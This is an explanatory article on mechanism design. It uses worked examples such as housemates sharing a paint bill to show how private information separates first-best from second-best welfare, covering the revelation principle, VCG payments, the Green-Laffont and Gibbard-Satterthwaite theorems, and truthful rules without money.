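# First-best and second-best mechanisms: what it costs in welfare when people can misreport their private information

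## Background: the two benchmarks and why private information separates them (1956 to 1979)

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write the rules for a collective decision, such as an auction, a vote or a way of sharing a bill, when participants know things that the rule-maker cannot observe. Economists measure such rules against two benchmarks. The first best is the most welfare a group could reach if everyone's private information were public. The second best is the most it can reach when people will misreport that information whenever doing so benefits them. The gap between the two is the welfare lost because information is private, and since the 1970s theorists have been working out when this gap exists and how large it is.

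*Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014), a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with two housemates, Jack and Jill, who share a room that would cost $300 to paint. Each knows the most he or she would pay for fresh paint, a figure between $0 and $300, but not the other's figure. If both values were public, they could simply paint whenever the values summed to more than $300, because some split of the bill would then leave both better off.

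Suppose they try to do this by writing down their values. If the total is above $300, they paint and split the $300 bill in proportion to the two numbers. Jack's value is $240. Say Jill writes hers honestly and, as far as Jack knows, every figure from $0 to $300 is equally likely. If he writes the number r, the job goes ahead whenever Jill's value x is above 300 − r, and his gain is then 240 − 300r/(r + x). Averaged over Jill's possible values, his gain is r × (0.8 − ln(1 + r/300)) dollars. Writing his true value (r = 240) earns him about $51 on average, while writing $170 earns him almost $60. Writing the lower number sometimes prevents a job he would have liked, but it reduces his share every time the job goes ahead.

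Jill has the same reason to understate her value. Even if only Jack understates his, the room stays unpainted whenever Jill's value is under $130, although painting it is worthwhile once her value passes $60.

### The terms, applied to the room

Jack and Jill are the agents, and the designer is whoever writes the rules. An agent's type is what they privately know. Jack's type here is just his value, $240, though in richer problems a type can also include beliefs about other people. The prior is the probability distribution from which the types are drawn. In the room example, each housemate's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $300, independently of the other's, and both housemates know this.

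A mechanism consists of the messages each agent may send and a rule that turns those messages into an outcome, including any payments. The proportional split is a mechanism, and so is a vote in which the housemates paint, paying $150 each, only if both say yes. Economists call a mechanism direct when each agent's message is a report of their type, as in the proportional split.

A strategy is a plan for which message to send given one's type. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi extended equilibrium to games with private information, in which each player maximises their average payoff over the types the others might have. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the proportional split, because Jack gains about $9 by misreporting.

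A direct mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if telling the truth is each agent's best choice on average, provided the others tell the truth. It is strategyproof if telling the truth is a best choice whatever the others report. One of badger's rules for the room is Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategyproof. The housemates paint only if the reported values sum to more than $375. Each then pays $150, and the one with the higher report also gives the other a third of the difference. With a value of $240, Jack earns about $45 on average by reporting honestly, and no other report does better. Reporting $176, for example, earns him about $39. But if he knew Jill would report $200, he would do better to report $176, because the room would still get painted and he would pay $142 instead of $163.

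As a direct mechanism, the vote has them paint and pay $150 each if both reports exceed $150. This mechanism is strategyproof. Jack's report affects whether he agrees to pay $150 but not the price, so he can't gain by misreporting.

Two more conditions usually apply. The participation constraint requires that no agent, knowing his or her own type, expects to lose by taking part. "Always paint and split the bill evenly" violates it, because a housemate who values the paint at $40 loses $110. Budget balance requires that the mechanism need no outside money. In its strict form, contributions must cover the $300 in every case, while a looser form requires this only on average. The proportional split meets the strict form, but payments designed to make honesty optimal tend to violate budget balance.

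### First best and second best

The first best is the highest expected welfare that would be possible if types were known, and the second best is the highest possible subject to incentive, participation and budget constraints. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, a review of recent work, likewise distinguishes between optimising with the incentive and participation constraints and optimising without them.

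The second best for the room depends on which constraints the designer must respect. The two second-best rules below are badger's, for values spread evenly over $0 to $300. The frequencies and average gains follow from that prior.

| What the rule must achieve | Paint when | How often | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra: types are public (first best) | the values sum to more than $300 | 50% | $50.00 |
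| Honesty is best on average | the values sum to more than $375 | 28% | $42.19 |
| Honesty is best whatever the other reports | both values exceed $150 | 25% | $37.50 |

The housemates lose about a sixth of the possible gain to private information if honesty only has to be each one's best choice on average, and a quarter if it has to be the best choice in every case. Without the participation constraint, or with a landlord who covers any shortfall, the second best can equal the first best.

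In the middle row, the rule forbids painting even when both housemates can see that it is worth it, as when their reports sum to $350. Without this refusal, a housemate could understate with no real risk of losing the paint job.

The term "second best" comes from work on optimal policy under constraints. James Meade used it in a 1955 book on trade policy, and a year later Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, two economists at the London School of Economics, generalised the idea in *The General Theory of Second Best*. An efficient economy has to satisfy many conditions at once, such as every price equalling the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something blocks one of these conditions, it is in general no longer desirable to satisfy the others.

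Lancaster's illustration, which Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, reprints from his recollections, has three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that policy cannot change, and a regulated monopoly. If the two monopolies' goods are substitutes, the best regulated price is somewhat above cost rather than at cost, because pricing at cost would draw buyers away from the other monopoly's good, of which people already buy too little. The proof applies the ordinary method for constrained maximisation twice, the second time with one of the first-best conditions ruled out. By Lipsey's account, Lancaster worked it out in an afternoon, and the published version contained mathematical slips.

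The obstacles to the first best in the 1956 theory are monopolies, taxes and tariffs, not people misreporting their private information. The argument does not depend on what the obstacle is. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, counts any situation in which the first best is out of reach as a second-best situation, and extends the theorem to the maximisation of any objective, not only welfare. Later economists added private information to the obstacles. *Second‐Best Theory*, a survey of the six decades after the 1956 paper, names limited government information among the features of the world that modern second-best analysis starts from.

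### Hurwicz and the incentive to misreport

Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no procedure could ensure the right level of a public good, which is something everyone enjoys once anyone provides it. He reasoned that each person gains by sending "false signals" that understate how much he or she wants it. The painted room is a public good for two people, and Jack's $170 is a false signal of this kind.

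In 1960 the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a rule that turns them into outcomes. This let economists compare markets, central planning and other systems in one framework. That work left incentives aside, and early interest was mostly in how much communication and computation different systems needed. In 1972 Hurwicz asked whether people would want to send true messages, and introduced the term "incentive compatible". In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) calls this the pivotal moment for the field.

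Hurwicz's paper also contained a negative result about exchange economies, in which people own goods and trade them. If a mechanism must make honesty a best choice whatever others do, and leave nobody worse off than if they had stayed out, it cannot always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* states the participation requirement as a "no-trade option", meaning that everyone may keep what they brought. The intuition for the result is that a trader who pretends to be less eager gets better terms, and when traders do this they trade too little.

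This result applied to the strictest standard of honesty, and it did not measure the loss. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, lists the questions that remained open: whether efficiency is possible under a weaker notion of equilibrium and, if not, how large the unavoidable loss is. Answering either question seems to require a search through every conceivable mechanism, including sealed bids, many rounds of bargaining and games not yet invented.

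### The revelation principle

The revelation principle made the search over mechanisms manageable. Under this theorem, any outcome that agents reach in an equilibrium of any mechanism can also be reached by some direct mechanism in an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth.

The proof works by simulation, which the room example illustrates. Suppose each housemate writes down a bid. They paint if the bids sum to more than $300, and any excess is deducted equally from the two contributions. In one equilibrium, each housemate bids $25 plus two-thirds of his or her value instead of the full value. Jack, whose value is $240, bids $185, and Jill, if her value is $200, bids about $158. The bids exceed the cost by about $43, so Jack pays about $163.

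Jack and Jill could instead have a trusted friend bid for them. Each tells the friend their value, and the friend works out and enters the bid they would have made themselves. Neither can gain by lying to the friend because, as Myerson puts it, nobody can gain by lying to himself in a rational equilibrium. If Jack's value is $240 and he says $200, the friend bids $158 for him. Jack could have bid $158 himself in the original game, but he chose $185 because it was better for him.

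Nothing in this depends on paint. In general, let agent i with type tᵢ send the message sᵢ(tᵢ) in an equilibrium of some mechanism, and let h be the rule that turns messages into outcomes. Define a direct mechanism by

h\*(t₁, …, tₙ) = h(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)).

An agent of type t who reports t′ to the new mechanism gets what they would have gotten by sending the message s(t′) in the original game. Since s(t) was a best choice in that game, reporting t is a best choice in the new mechanism. The new mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if the original strategies were best on average, and strategyproof if they were best whatever the others did.

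Applying this construction to the bidding game gives the $375 rule, because two-thirds of the combined values plus $50 exceeds $300 exactly when the values sum to more than $375. The friend now shades Jack's reported value for him, openly and by a known formula, so the truthful version does no better than the game with understated bids.

Allan Gibbard gave the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, for strategies that are best whatever others do. Several researchers then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, including Bengt Holmström, Robert Rosenthal, and Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin working together. Myerson's version circulated in July 1977 in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* and was published in 1979.

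The search for the second best can be limited to mechanisms in which people report truthfully, because any other mechanism has a truthful equivalent with the same expected welfare. Finding the second best then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem of choosing the outcome and payments for each combination of types to maximise expected welfare. The solution must satisfy the participation and budget conditions, plus one inequality for each possible lie. Each inequality requires that a person be at least as well off telling the truth as telling that lie.

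In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller has an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator might propose trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at the price halfway between the two reports. A seller who values the object at $0 then expects 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $30 if he is honest but 0.5 × $90 = $45 if he claims $80. The plan fails because he gains by lying.

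A plan that treats the two sides alike can let the $0 seller and the $100 buyer, the two eager types, always trade with each other at $50. When only one side is eager, they trade with probability q, and the eager side makes a profit of y if they do. An eager seller expects 0.5qy + 25 from honesty and 0.5q(100 − y) from pretending to be reluctant, so honesty is a best choice only if q is at most 25/(50 − y). The reluctant buyer pays y for something worth $20 to her, so y can be at most 20. Raising y loosens the limit on q, so the best plan sets y = 20, which gives q = 5/6. The average gain from trade is then $33.33, against a first best of $35. In one case out of twelve, a trade that would benefit both sides does not happen. The mediator has to allow this, because if a seller claiming $80 could always trade with the $100 buyer, the $0 seller would claim $80 too.

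Direct mechanisms are more a tool for calculation than a recommendation. badger points out that real people may have types too complicated to report, may care about their privacy, or may doubt that the operator will stick to the rules once the reports are in. Designers usually solve the truthful problem and then look for a familiar procedure, like the bidding game, with the same outcome. The reduction also assumes that the designer knows the prior. Hartline notes that without that knowledge, considering only truthful mechanisms can itself reduce welfare.

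The revelation principle guarantees that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Under the $375 rule, if Jill reports $0 whatever her value, no report from Jack can make the total high enough for the room to be painted, so he may as well report $0 too.

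## Payments that make truth-telling optimal, and the money they need (1961 to 1979)

Under the $375 rule, Jack and Jill stay honest only because they sometimes leave the room unpainted when painting it would be worthwhile. A designer can instead always choose the efficient outcome and adjust what each person pays until lying no longer helps. The economist William Vickrey devised such payments in 1961, and a decade later Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, working separately, found a general formula. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the formula surprised economists, who had generally shared Samuelson's pessimism about public goods. However, the payments rarely add up to the cost.

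### The second-price auction

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Anyone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, so people bid less. Vickrey calculated how much less in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. If each of N bidders has a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value, which is half the value with two bidders and nine-tenths with ten. Everyone bids the same fraction of their value, so the object still goes to the person who values it most.

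When bidders differ, an auction in which the winner pays their own bid may not give the object to the bidder who values it most. In one of Vickrey's cases, everybody knows that one bidder values the object at 0.8, while the other's value could be anything from 0 to 1. The first bidder has to be unpredictable, and bids at random between 0.4 and 0.64. A rival whose value is 0.7 bids about 0.57 and sometimes wins, although the object is worth more to the first bidder.

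Vickrey's remedy was to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the object at $100 and the best rival bid is $80. Any bid above $80 wins at a price of $80, and a bid below $80 forgoes a $20 gain. If the best rival bid is $120, the bidder can win only by paying $120 for something worth $100. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so no bid beats the true value, whatever the rivals do. Bidders therefore don't need to guess what their rivals will bid. The auction also has equilibria in which some bidders don't bid their true values.

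The money causes no trouble here because it goes to a seller who has nothing to report. Vickrey also considered a market in which both buyers and sellers have something to report. A public agency asks every trader how much they would trade at each price, then buys the whole supply of a commodity and resells it. If everyone traded at the single price that balances supply and demand, a large seller could gain by understating supply to push that price up. So for a seller's rth unit, the agency pays the price that would have balanced the market if he had supplied only r units. This is more than the balancing price on every unit but the last. Under the corresponding rule, buyers pay less than the balancing price.

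Traders then do best by reporting their true schedules, but the agency loses money on both sides of the market. Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify the full scheme, since the taxes needed to fund it also cause harm. He looked for cheaper versions, but each one either needed outside information about the right price or gave traders a reason to lie again.

### The general rule

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a conglomerate whose head allocates resources among divisions based on their managers' messages. Each division keeps its own profit, so a manager may gain by sending false information. Profit-sharing would fix this only if the head could observe every division's profit, and one manager's bad decision would then cut everyone's pay. Under Groves's rule, the head calculates what the other divisions should earn, given all the messages, and pays each manager that sum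 minus a constant. Each manager's income then moves one for one with the profit of the whole company, and the head does not need to know whether any message is true.

The same idea works for any group decision. Let vᵢ(d) be what decision d is worth to agent i in money, and assume that this figure does not depend on how rich i is. The designer picks the decision d\* with the highest total of reported values v̂, counting any cost as a negative value. Agent i then pays

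pᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(d\*),

where hᵢ can depend on the other agents' reports but not on i's own. Honesty is optimal for the following reasons.

1. Agent i ends up with vᵢ(d\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(d\*) − hᵢ.
2. Nothing i reports can change hᵢ, so i can ignore it.
3. What remains is the group's total value, with i's true value and everyone else's reported values. Agent i's report affects it only by changing the decision.
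4. The designer chooses the decision that maximises the total of the reports. If i reports honestly, that total is exactly the one i wants to maximise, so no lie can do better.

Step 4 holds whether or not the others are honest, so the rule is strategyproof. It is also efficient, because it always picks the best decision for the reported values.

The choice of hᵢ is open, and Clarke set it to the highest total value the others could have achieved without agent i. Each agent then pays the amount by which their presence leaves the others worse off. The second-price auction is a special case. Without the winner, the second-highest bidder would have received the object, so the winner pays that bidder's value. The losers pay nothing because their presence doesn't change the outcome for the others. Economists often call Clarke's version the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

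The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* credits Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with proving in 1977 that, when agents could have any preferences, every efficient and strategyproof rule has payments of this form. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to narrower sets of preferences that are smoothly connected. A designer who insists on both efficiency and strategyproofness can therefore adjust only the terms hᵢ.

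### The missing $50

In the room-painting example, the simplest choice is to set both of these terms to zero. If the reports sum to more than $300, the housemates paint, and each pays $300 minus the other's report. Suppose Jack values the painting at $200 and Jill values it at $150. They paint, and Jack pays $150 and Jill pays $100. Together they pay $250, which is $50 less than the $300 bill.

The surplus from painting is also $50, since $350 of value costs $300. Jack gains $200 − $150 = $50 and Jill gains $150 − $100 = $50, so each of them receives the entire surplus. This makes them honest, but painting creates only $50 of surplus, so somebody outside has to supply the other $50. With n people, the shortfall is n − 1 times the surplus. For values spread evenly over $0 to $300, a landlord who covered the shortfall would pay $50 on average, which is the whole average gain in the first best.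 In the worst case, when both values are $300, he would pay the entire $300 bill.

The housemates can also cheat together. If both report $300, they each pay nothing. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, noticed that any two people could help each other this way by announcing enormous values.

They were mainly concerned with how expensive the subsidies become when many people take part. Treating every dollar of subsidy as pure loss, they asked how large a random sample a government should consult about a project. A larger sample lowers the risk of a wrong decision for everyone left out, but the subsidies grow with the square of the sample size. The best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one simulation, where the government initially leaned neither for nor against the project, the best size was 238 people out of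 a million and 1,300 out of a hundred million.

### Clarke's version collects too much

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, avoided the shortfall by assigning everyone a share of the cost in advance. In the room example, each housemate is responsible for $150, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays an extra charge equal to the other's loss.

Suppose painting is worth $240 to Jack and $100 to Jill, and each would pay half of the $300 bill. Jack would gain $90 and Jill would lose $50, so they paint. Jill on her own would have refused, so Jack pays a $50 charge on top of his $150 share. Together they pay $350, $50 more than the bill. If Jack's value were $200 and Jill's $60, they would not paint, and Jill would owe $50 for stopping a job that would have left Jack $50 better off.

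If Jill expected to receive Jack's $50 as compensation for losing by the decision, she would understate her value. By reporting $61 instead of $100, she would raise Jack's charge to $89 without stopping the job. The money therefore has to go somewhere that doesn't affect the incentives, which may mean outside the household.

On average the two of them would lose $25 this way, half of the $50 that efficient painting is worth. They would keep $25, less than the $37.50 they get from voting and splitting the bill, which leads to worse decisions but wastes no money.

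Clarke expected the excess to be tiny in larger groups. For a good that people can buy in any quantity, and under simplifying assumptions about demand, he estimated the excess at (D²/2)/(n − 1) of total cost. Here n is the number of people, and D is the relative gap between a person's assigned price and the price that the others' demands leave him to pay for the last unit. With a gap of a tenth and eleven people, the excess is 0.05% of the cost. The estimate does not apply to two housemates making a yes-or-no decision.

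### The Green-Laffont theorem

The first version of the room payments collects too little and Clarke's collects too much. Green and Laffont proved that, in general, no rule can be strategyproof, always make the efficient decision and have payments that exactly match the cost in every case.

The room example shows why. Every efficient and strategyproof rule is the first version, where the shortfall equals the surplus, plus a charge a(y) for Jack that depends only on Jill's report y and a charge b(x) for Jill that depends only on Jack's report x. To balance the budget, a(y) + b(x) must equal the shortfall for every pair of reports, such as $100 and $250.

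| | Jill reports $100 | Jill reports $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Jack reports $100 | shortfall $0 | shortfall $50 |
| Jack reports $250 | shortfall $50 | shortfall $200 |

Both diagonals of the table contain the same four charges, a(100), a(250), b(100) and b(250), so the charges on each diagonal must have the same total. But the shortfalls add up to $200 on one diagonal and $100 on the other, so no charges can exactly cover both.

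Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that the failure the theorem identifies is widespread. In a broad class of problems, including some with public goods and some with private ones, a strategyproof rule fails to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome for virtually all combinations of values. A rule that makes the right decision but burns money also fails, because the group could have kept the money.

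### Balancing the budget when honesty is best only on average

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, published in 1979, escaped the theorem by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility. Kenneth Arrow independently constructed a similar mechanism the same year. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism. An agent no longer receives the others' actual reported gains, but the gains that his own report would bring them on average, given the prior. The others fund this payment. Their reports do not affect its size, so funding it does not change what they want to say.

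In the room-painting example, the housemates paint whenever their reports sum to more than $300, and each contributes $150. If Jack reports $200, they paint when Jill's value is above $100. Averaged over all her possible values, Jill gains $33.33 after paying her share, so she pays Jack that amount. If she reports $150, the same calculation for Jack gives $37.50, which he pays her. On net, Jack pays Jill $4.17. He therefore pays $154.17 in total and she pays $145.83, which covers the $300 bill exactly. If they do not paint, only the side payment changes hands, so the budget still balances.

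Jack's average gain from painting, plus the payment he receives, equals the average combined gain of the two of them. He therefore wants the efficient decision and gets it by telling the truth. But this holds only on average, so the mechanism, like the $375 rule, is not strategyproof.

For these values the net side payment depends on the squares of the distances between each report and $150. Quadratic voting, a later proposal, also uses a quadratic payment, because the price of casting several votes rises with the square of their number. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace quadratic voting back through the expected-externality mechanism to Vickrey.

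The mechanism reaches the first best, with its average gain of $50, and needs no outside money, but some housemates expect to lose by taking part. A housemate with value v expects to gain v²/600 − 25 dollars. Jack, who values the paint at $240, expects to gain $71, while someone who values it at $40 expects to lose about $22. Anyone whose value is below roughly $122, about two-fifths of all types, would rather stay out.

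A cruder rule gives every type the same average result. It keeps the first version of the room payments, which falls $50 short on average, and charges each housemate a flat $25. Honesty is still optimal in every case, because the fee does not depend on reports, but the budget balances only on average. Housemates with low values lose under this rule too, since they pay the fee and get little from the paint. Redesigning the payments cannot solve this, because efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary participation generally conflict, as Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. The expected-externality mechanism therefore suits an organisation that can compel people to take part, such as a government that can tax them.

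### Handing the excess back

When participation is voluntary and honesty has to be optimal in every case, a designer can still try to waste less money. If four siblings who inherit a painting hold a second-price auction among themselves, the winner's payment has to leave the family, because sharing it equally would give the losers a reason to bid up the price.

In 2006 Ruggiero Cavallo proposed paying each of n bidders 1/n of the second-highest bid among the other bidders. Nobody's own bid affects their rebate, so truthful bidding remains optimal. Suppose the four siblings bid $100, $80, $60 and $40. The winner pays $80. The two highest bidders each get back a quarter of $60, and the other two each get a quarter of $80, so $70 of the $80 returns to the family. The rebates can never exceed the payment. In the worst case, when only two siblings want the painting, half the money comes back.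 With n bidders the guaranteed fraction is (n − 2)/n.

Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer found the rule with the best guarantee in 2009. For four bidders, it pays each one two-sevenths of the second-highest other bid minus one-seventh of the third-highest. This always returns at least four-sevenths of the money, or 57%. For n bidders and one object the guaranteed fraction is

1 − (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1),

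which is 98% with ten bidders, against 80% under Cavallo's rule. Hervé Moulin, who measured the waste against the value that the efficient allocation creates, independently reached essentially the same rule that year.

A rule with a better guarantee can still return less money in some cases. For the siblings' bids above, Guo and Conitzer's rule returns about $54, while Cavallo's returns $70. So Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, looked for rules that never run a deficit and that no other such rule matches or beats in every case. With only two bidders, neither rule returns anything, because each bidder's rebate could depend only on the other's bid.

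The combinations below apply to problems like the painted room, where several people each have private information. A "no" in the last column means the designer has to settle for a second-best decision.

| Honesty must be best | Budget | Taking part | Can the decision always be efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| whatever others report | an outsider covers any shortfall | voluntary | yes |
| whatever others report | covers the cost in every case, may exceed it | compulsory | yes, but the group loses the excess |
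| whatever others report | balances on average | compulsory | yes, with flat fees |
| whatever others report | balances exactly in every case | compulsory | no (Green-Laffont theorem) |
| on average | balances exactly in every case | compulsory | yes (expected-externality mechanism) |
| on average | needs no outside money on average | voluntary | no, in general |

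## Truthfulness without payments: votes, compromises and preference labels (1973 to 2026)

The payment rules so far all make people bear the effect their reports have on others, but often the designer cannot charge anyone. Voters don't pay when their candidate wins, and law or custom rules out using prices to allocate public housing and school places or to settle most family disputes. The designer can then encourage honesty only by changing how the decision is made, which can make the decision worse. The loss ranges from nothing to almost all of the welfare at stake.

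### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose five housemates vote on a colour for their room. Each names one colour and the most popular wins, with ties broken alphabetically. Two housemates like blue best, then green, then white. Two like green best, then blue, then white. The fifth likes white best, then green, then blue. If everyone votes honestly, blue and green tie and blue wins, which is the fifth housemate's last choice. So the fifth votes for green instead, and green wins. This leaves the two who wanted blue worse off, but there is no payment to make the fifth housemate take their loss into account.

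Other ways of counting votes have the same weakness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in a paper published in 1975. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, a set of lecture notes, contrasts the result with Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about rules that must rank every option for the group. Picking a single winner looks like an easier task, but it leads to a similar impossibility. The theorem applies under these conditions:

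- The rule always picks exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.

A rule that meets these conditions is strategyproof only if it has a dictator, a fixed voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. Gibbard (1973) derived this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* from a broader result about games. Unless a game is trivial, some player could have tastes for which no strategy is best whatever the others do.

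With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting against your preferred option can only help the other one. But a vote doesn't measure how much people care. If two housemates prefer white by $10 each and a third prefers blue by $100, white wins although blue would create $80 more value.

Adding chance helps only a little. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that any strategyproof rule that turns voters' rankings into a lottery over the options is itself a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either only one voter can affect the outcome or only two fixed options can win. If the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and picks that voter's favorite option.

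With payments, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet reached the first best by requiring honesty to be optimal only on average (Bayesian incentive compatibility), but this does not work without payments. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023), Kikuchi and Koriyama considered rules that may respond to how strongly people feel as well as to their rankings. They called a rule efficient if no other rule would give someone more on average without giving anyone else less, and proved that only a dictatorship is both efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible. The result covers any number of people and options, even two, and allows people's values to be correlated, provided every combination of values is possible.

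The proof uses people's incentive to exaggerate. An efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of everyone's values. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of at most one half. That person does better by reporting the highest possible value for their favourite option and the lowest possible value for their least favourite, whatever the true values are.

### A compromise between two people

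*Efficient Compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) goes beyond the impossibility by measuring how much welfare is lost when a couple chooses a restaurant. One prefers Italian food to English and English to Chinese, the other has the opposite ranking, and both know this. Each values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. Each values the English restaurant at a figure between 0 and 1 that only that person knows.

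If both people count equally, the first best is to go to the English restaurant whenever their values for it sum to more than 1. Otherwise, going to either person's favourite is first best, because it gives one person 1 and the other 0.

Suppose a coin toss decides between the favourites when the compromise is not chosen, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone with a value of 0.6 who reports it honestly gets the compromise 60% of the time and their favourite 20% of the time, for an average of 0.56. Claiming a value of 1 would guarantee them the compromise, which is worth 0.6. Someone with a value of 0.4 averages 0.46 by reporting it honestly and 0.5 by claiming 0.

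The couple can still use probability in place of money. A person who wants the compromise more often can accept a lower chance of their favourite in exchange. When values are evenly spread, they cannot give up enough of that chance, as the following calculation shows.

1. Under the first best, a person with value t gets the compromise with probability t, because the other person's value exceeds 1 − t that often.
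2. Reporting slightly more than t adds a little to that probability, and each unit of probability is worth t. For honesty to be optimal, the chance of the favourite has to fall by t for each unit gained. Between a value of 0 and a value of t, these reductions add up to t²/2.
3. A person with value 1 always gets the compromise, so their chance of the favourite is 0. Working back from there, a person with value t must get the favourite with probability (1 − t²)/2.
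4. This averages 1/3 for each person, and the compromise happens half the time. The three probabilities sum to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, but probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

Börgers and Postl proved the impossibility for any smooth distribution that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The excess of 1/6 resembles the $50 average shortfall in the painted room. A flat fee could cover that shortfall if the housemates had to take part, but the couple cannot use one, because a person with value 1 has no chance of getting the favourite left to give up.

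They found no formula for the second best, so they computed it with 80 possible values per person. The best truthful rule is almost identical to the first best. Under it, the couple compromise whenever their values sum to more than 1, unless one of them values the compromise at less than about 0.08. The rule loses about 0.015% of first-best welfare. Across 100 distributions of values, the loss never reached 0.025%.

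The loss is small because when the couple don't compromise, their total welfare is the same whichever favourite they choose. The designer can therefore reward honesty by changing the odds between the two favourites, without lowering total welfare. If the designer gives one person's welfare more weight, changing the odds does lower the weighted total, because it sometimes means choosing the favourite of the person with less weight. The loss then rises to at most about 5%. It falls again as the weights become more unequal, because the couple should then compromise less often and need fewer incentives.

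Lotteries can sometimes remove the loss completely. *Who Cares More?* (Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv, 2021) studies goods that everyone ranks the same way, such as appointments, where earlier is better. When some people are more impatient than others, the first best can be to give patient people middling dates and impatient people a gamble between a very early date and a very late one, because an impatient person who misses the early dates loses little by waiting even longer. In some cases each group prefers its own allocation, so nobody gains by lying. This doesn't contradict Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem, which assumes that any combination of values is possible.

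In other cases, patient people would prefer the gamble to their own option. The second-best mechanism may then leave some impatient people without an appointment even though there are enough for everyone. The impatient group loses little, since they place a low value on the late dates, but the gamble becomes less attractive to patient people.

### Placing a bus stop and cutting a cake

Restricting the preferences people can have also gets around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. In *Approximate mechanism design without money*, first presented in 2009, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) considered where to put a public facility on a line when each person wants it as close as possible. If the facility is a bus stop, no resident can rank one end of the street first, the other end second and the middle last.

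Suppose five residents live at positions 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The median position is 2. Moving the stop to the right of it would take three residents farther away and bring only two closer, so the median minimises the total distance. Choosing the median is also strategyproof. The resident at 6 would like the stop farther right, but claiming to live at 20 would leave it at 2, and claiming to live at 0 would move it left to 1. If the rule used the average position instead, the resident at 10 could move the stop from 3.8 to 5.8 by claiming to live at 20.

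A truthful rule can therefore minimise the total distance, but no truthful rule can always minimise the longest distance that anyone has to travel. The location that minimises it is halfway between the two outermost residents, and either of them can shift it by claiming to live farther out. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that any truthful rule that doesn't use chance will, in some cases, make the longest distance at least twice the minimum possible.

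To see why, suppose a truthful rule always did better than that. With two residents at 0 and 1, the best location is 1/2 and the longest distance is 1/2. The rule can't put the stop at 0 or 1, because someone would then be a full unit away, so it picks some point y in between. Now suppose the second resident lives at y instead of 1. By the same reasoning, the rule has to put the stop strictly between 0 and y. But the resident at y can move the stop to y by claiming to live at 1, so the rule isn't truthful.

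The median reaches this factor of two. Shah notes in his lecture slides that always choosing the leftmost reported position does too.

A lottery does better if it chooses the leftmost position with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the rightmost resident claims to live a distance d farther out, there is a one-in-four chance that the stop ends up d away instead of at their door, and a one-in-two chance that it ends up d/2 closer. These effects cancel on average, so the resident gains nothing by lying. The longest distance is on average 1.5 times the minimum, and no truthful lottery can guarantee a lower ratio.

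Requiring truthfulness loses less welfare when two people share a cake. In Maya and Nisan's *Incentive Compatible Two Player Cake Cutting* (2012), each player wants certain parts of the cake, values them evenly and doesn't care about the rest. A player who gets everything they want receives a value of 1. Maya and Nisan proved that no truthful rule that wastes none of the wanted cake can guarantee more than 1/(8 − 4√3), or about 93%, of the highest possible total value, even with lotteries.

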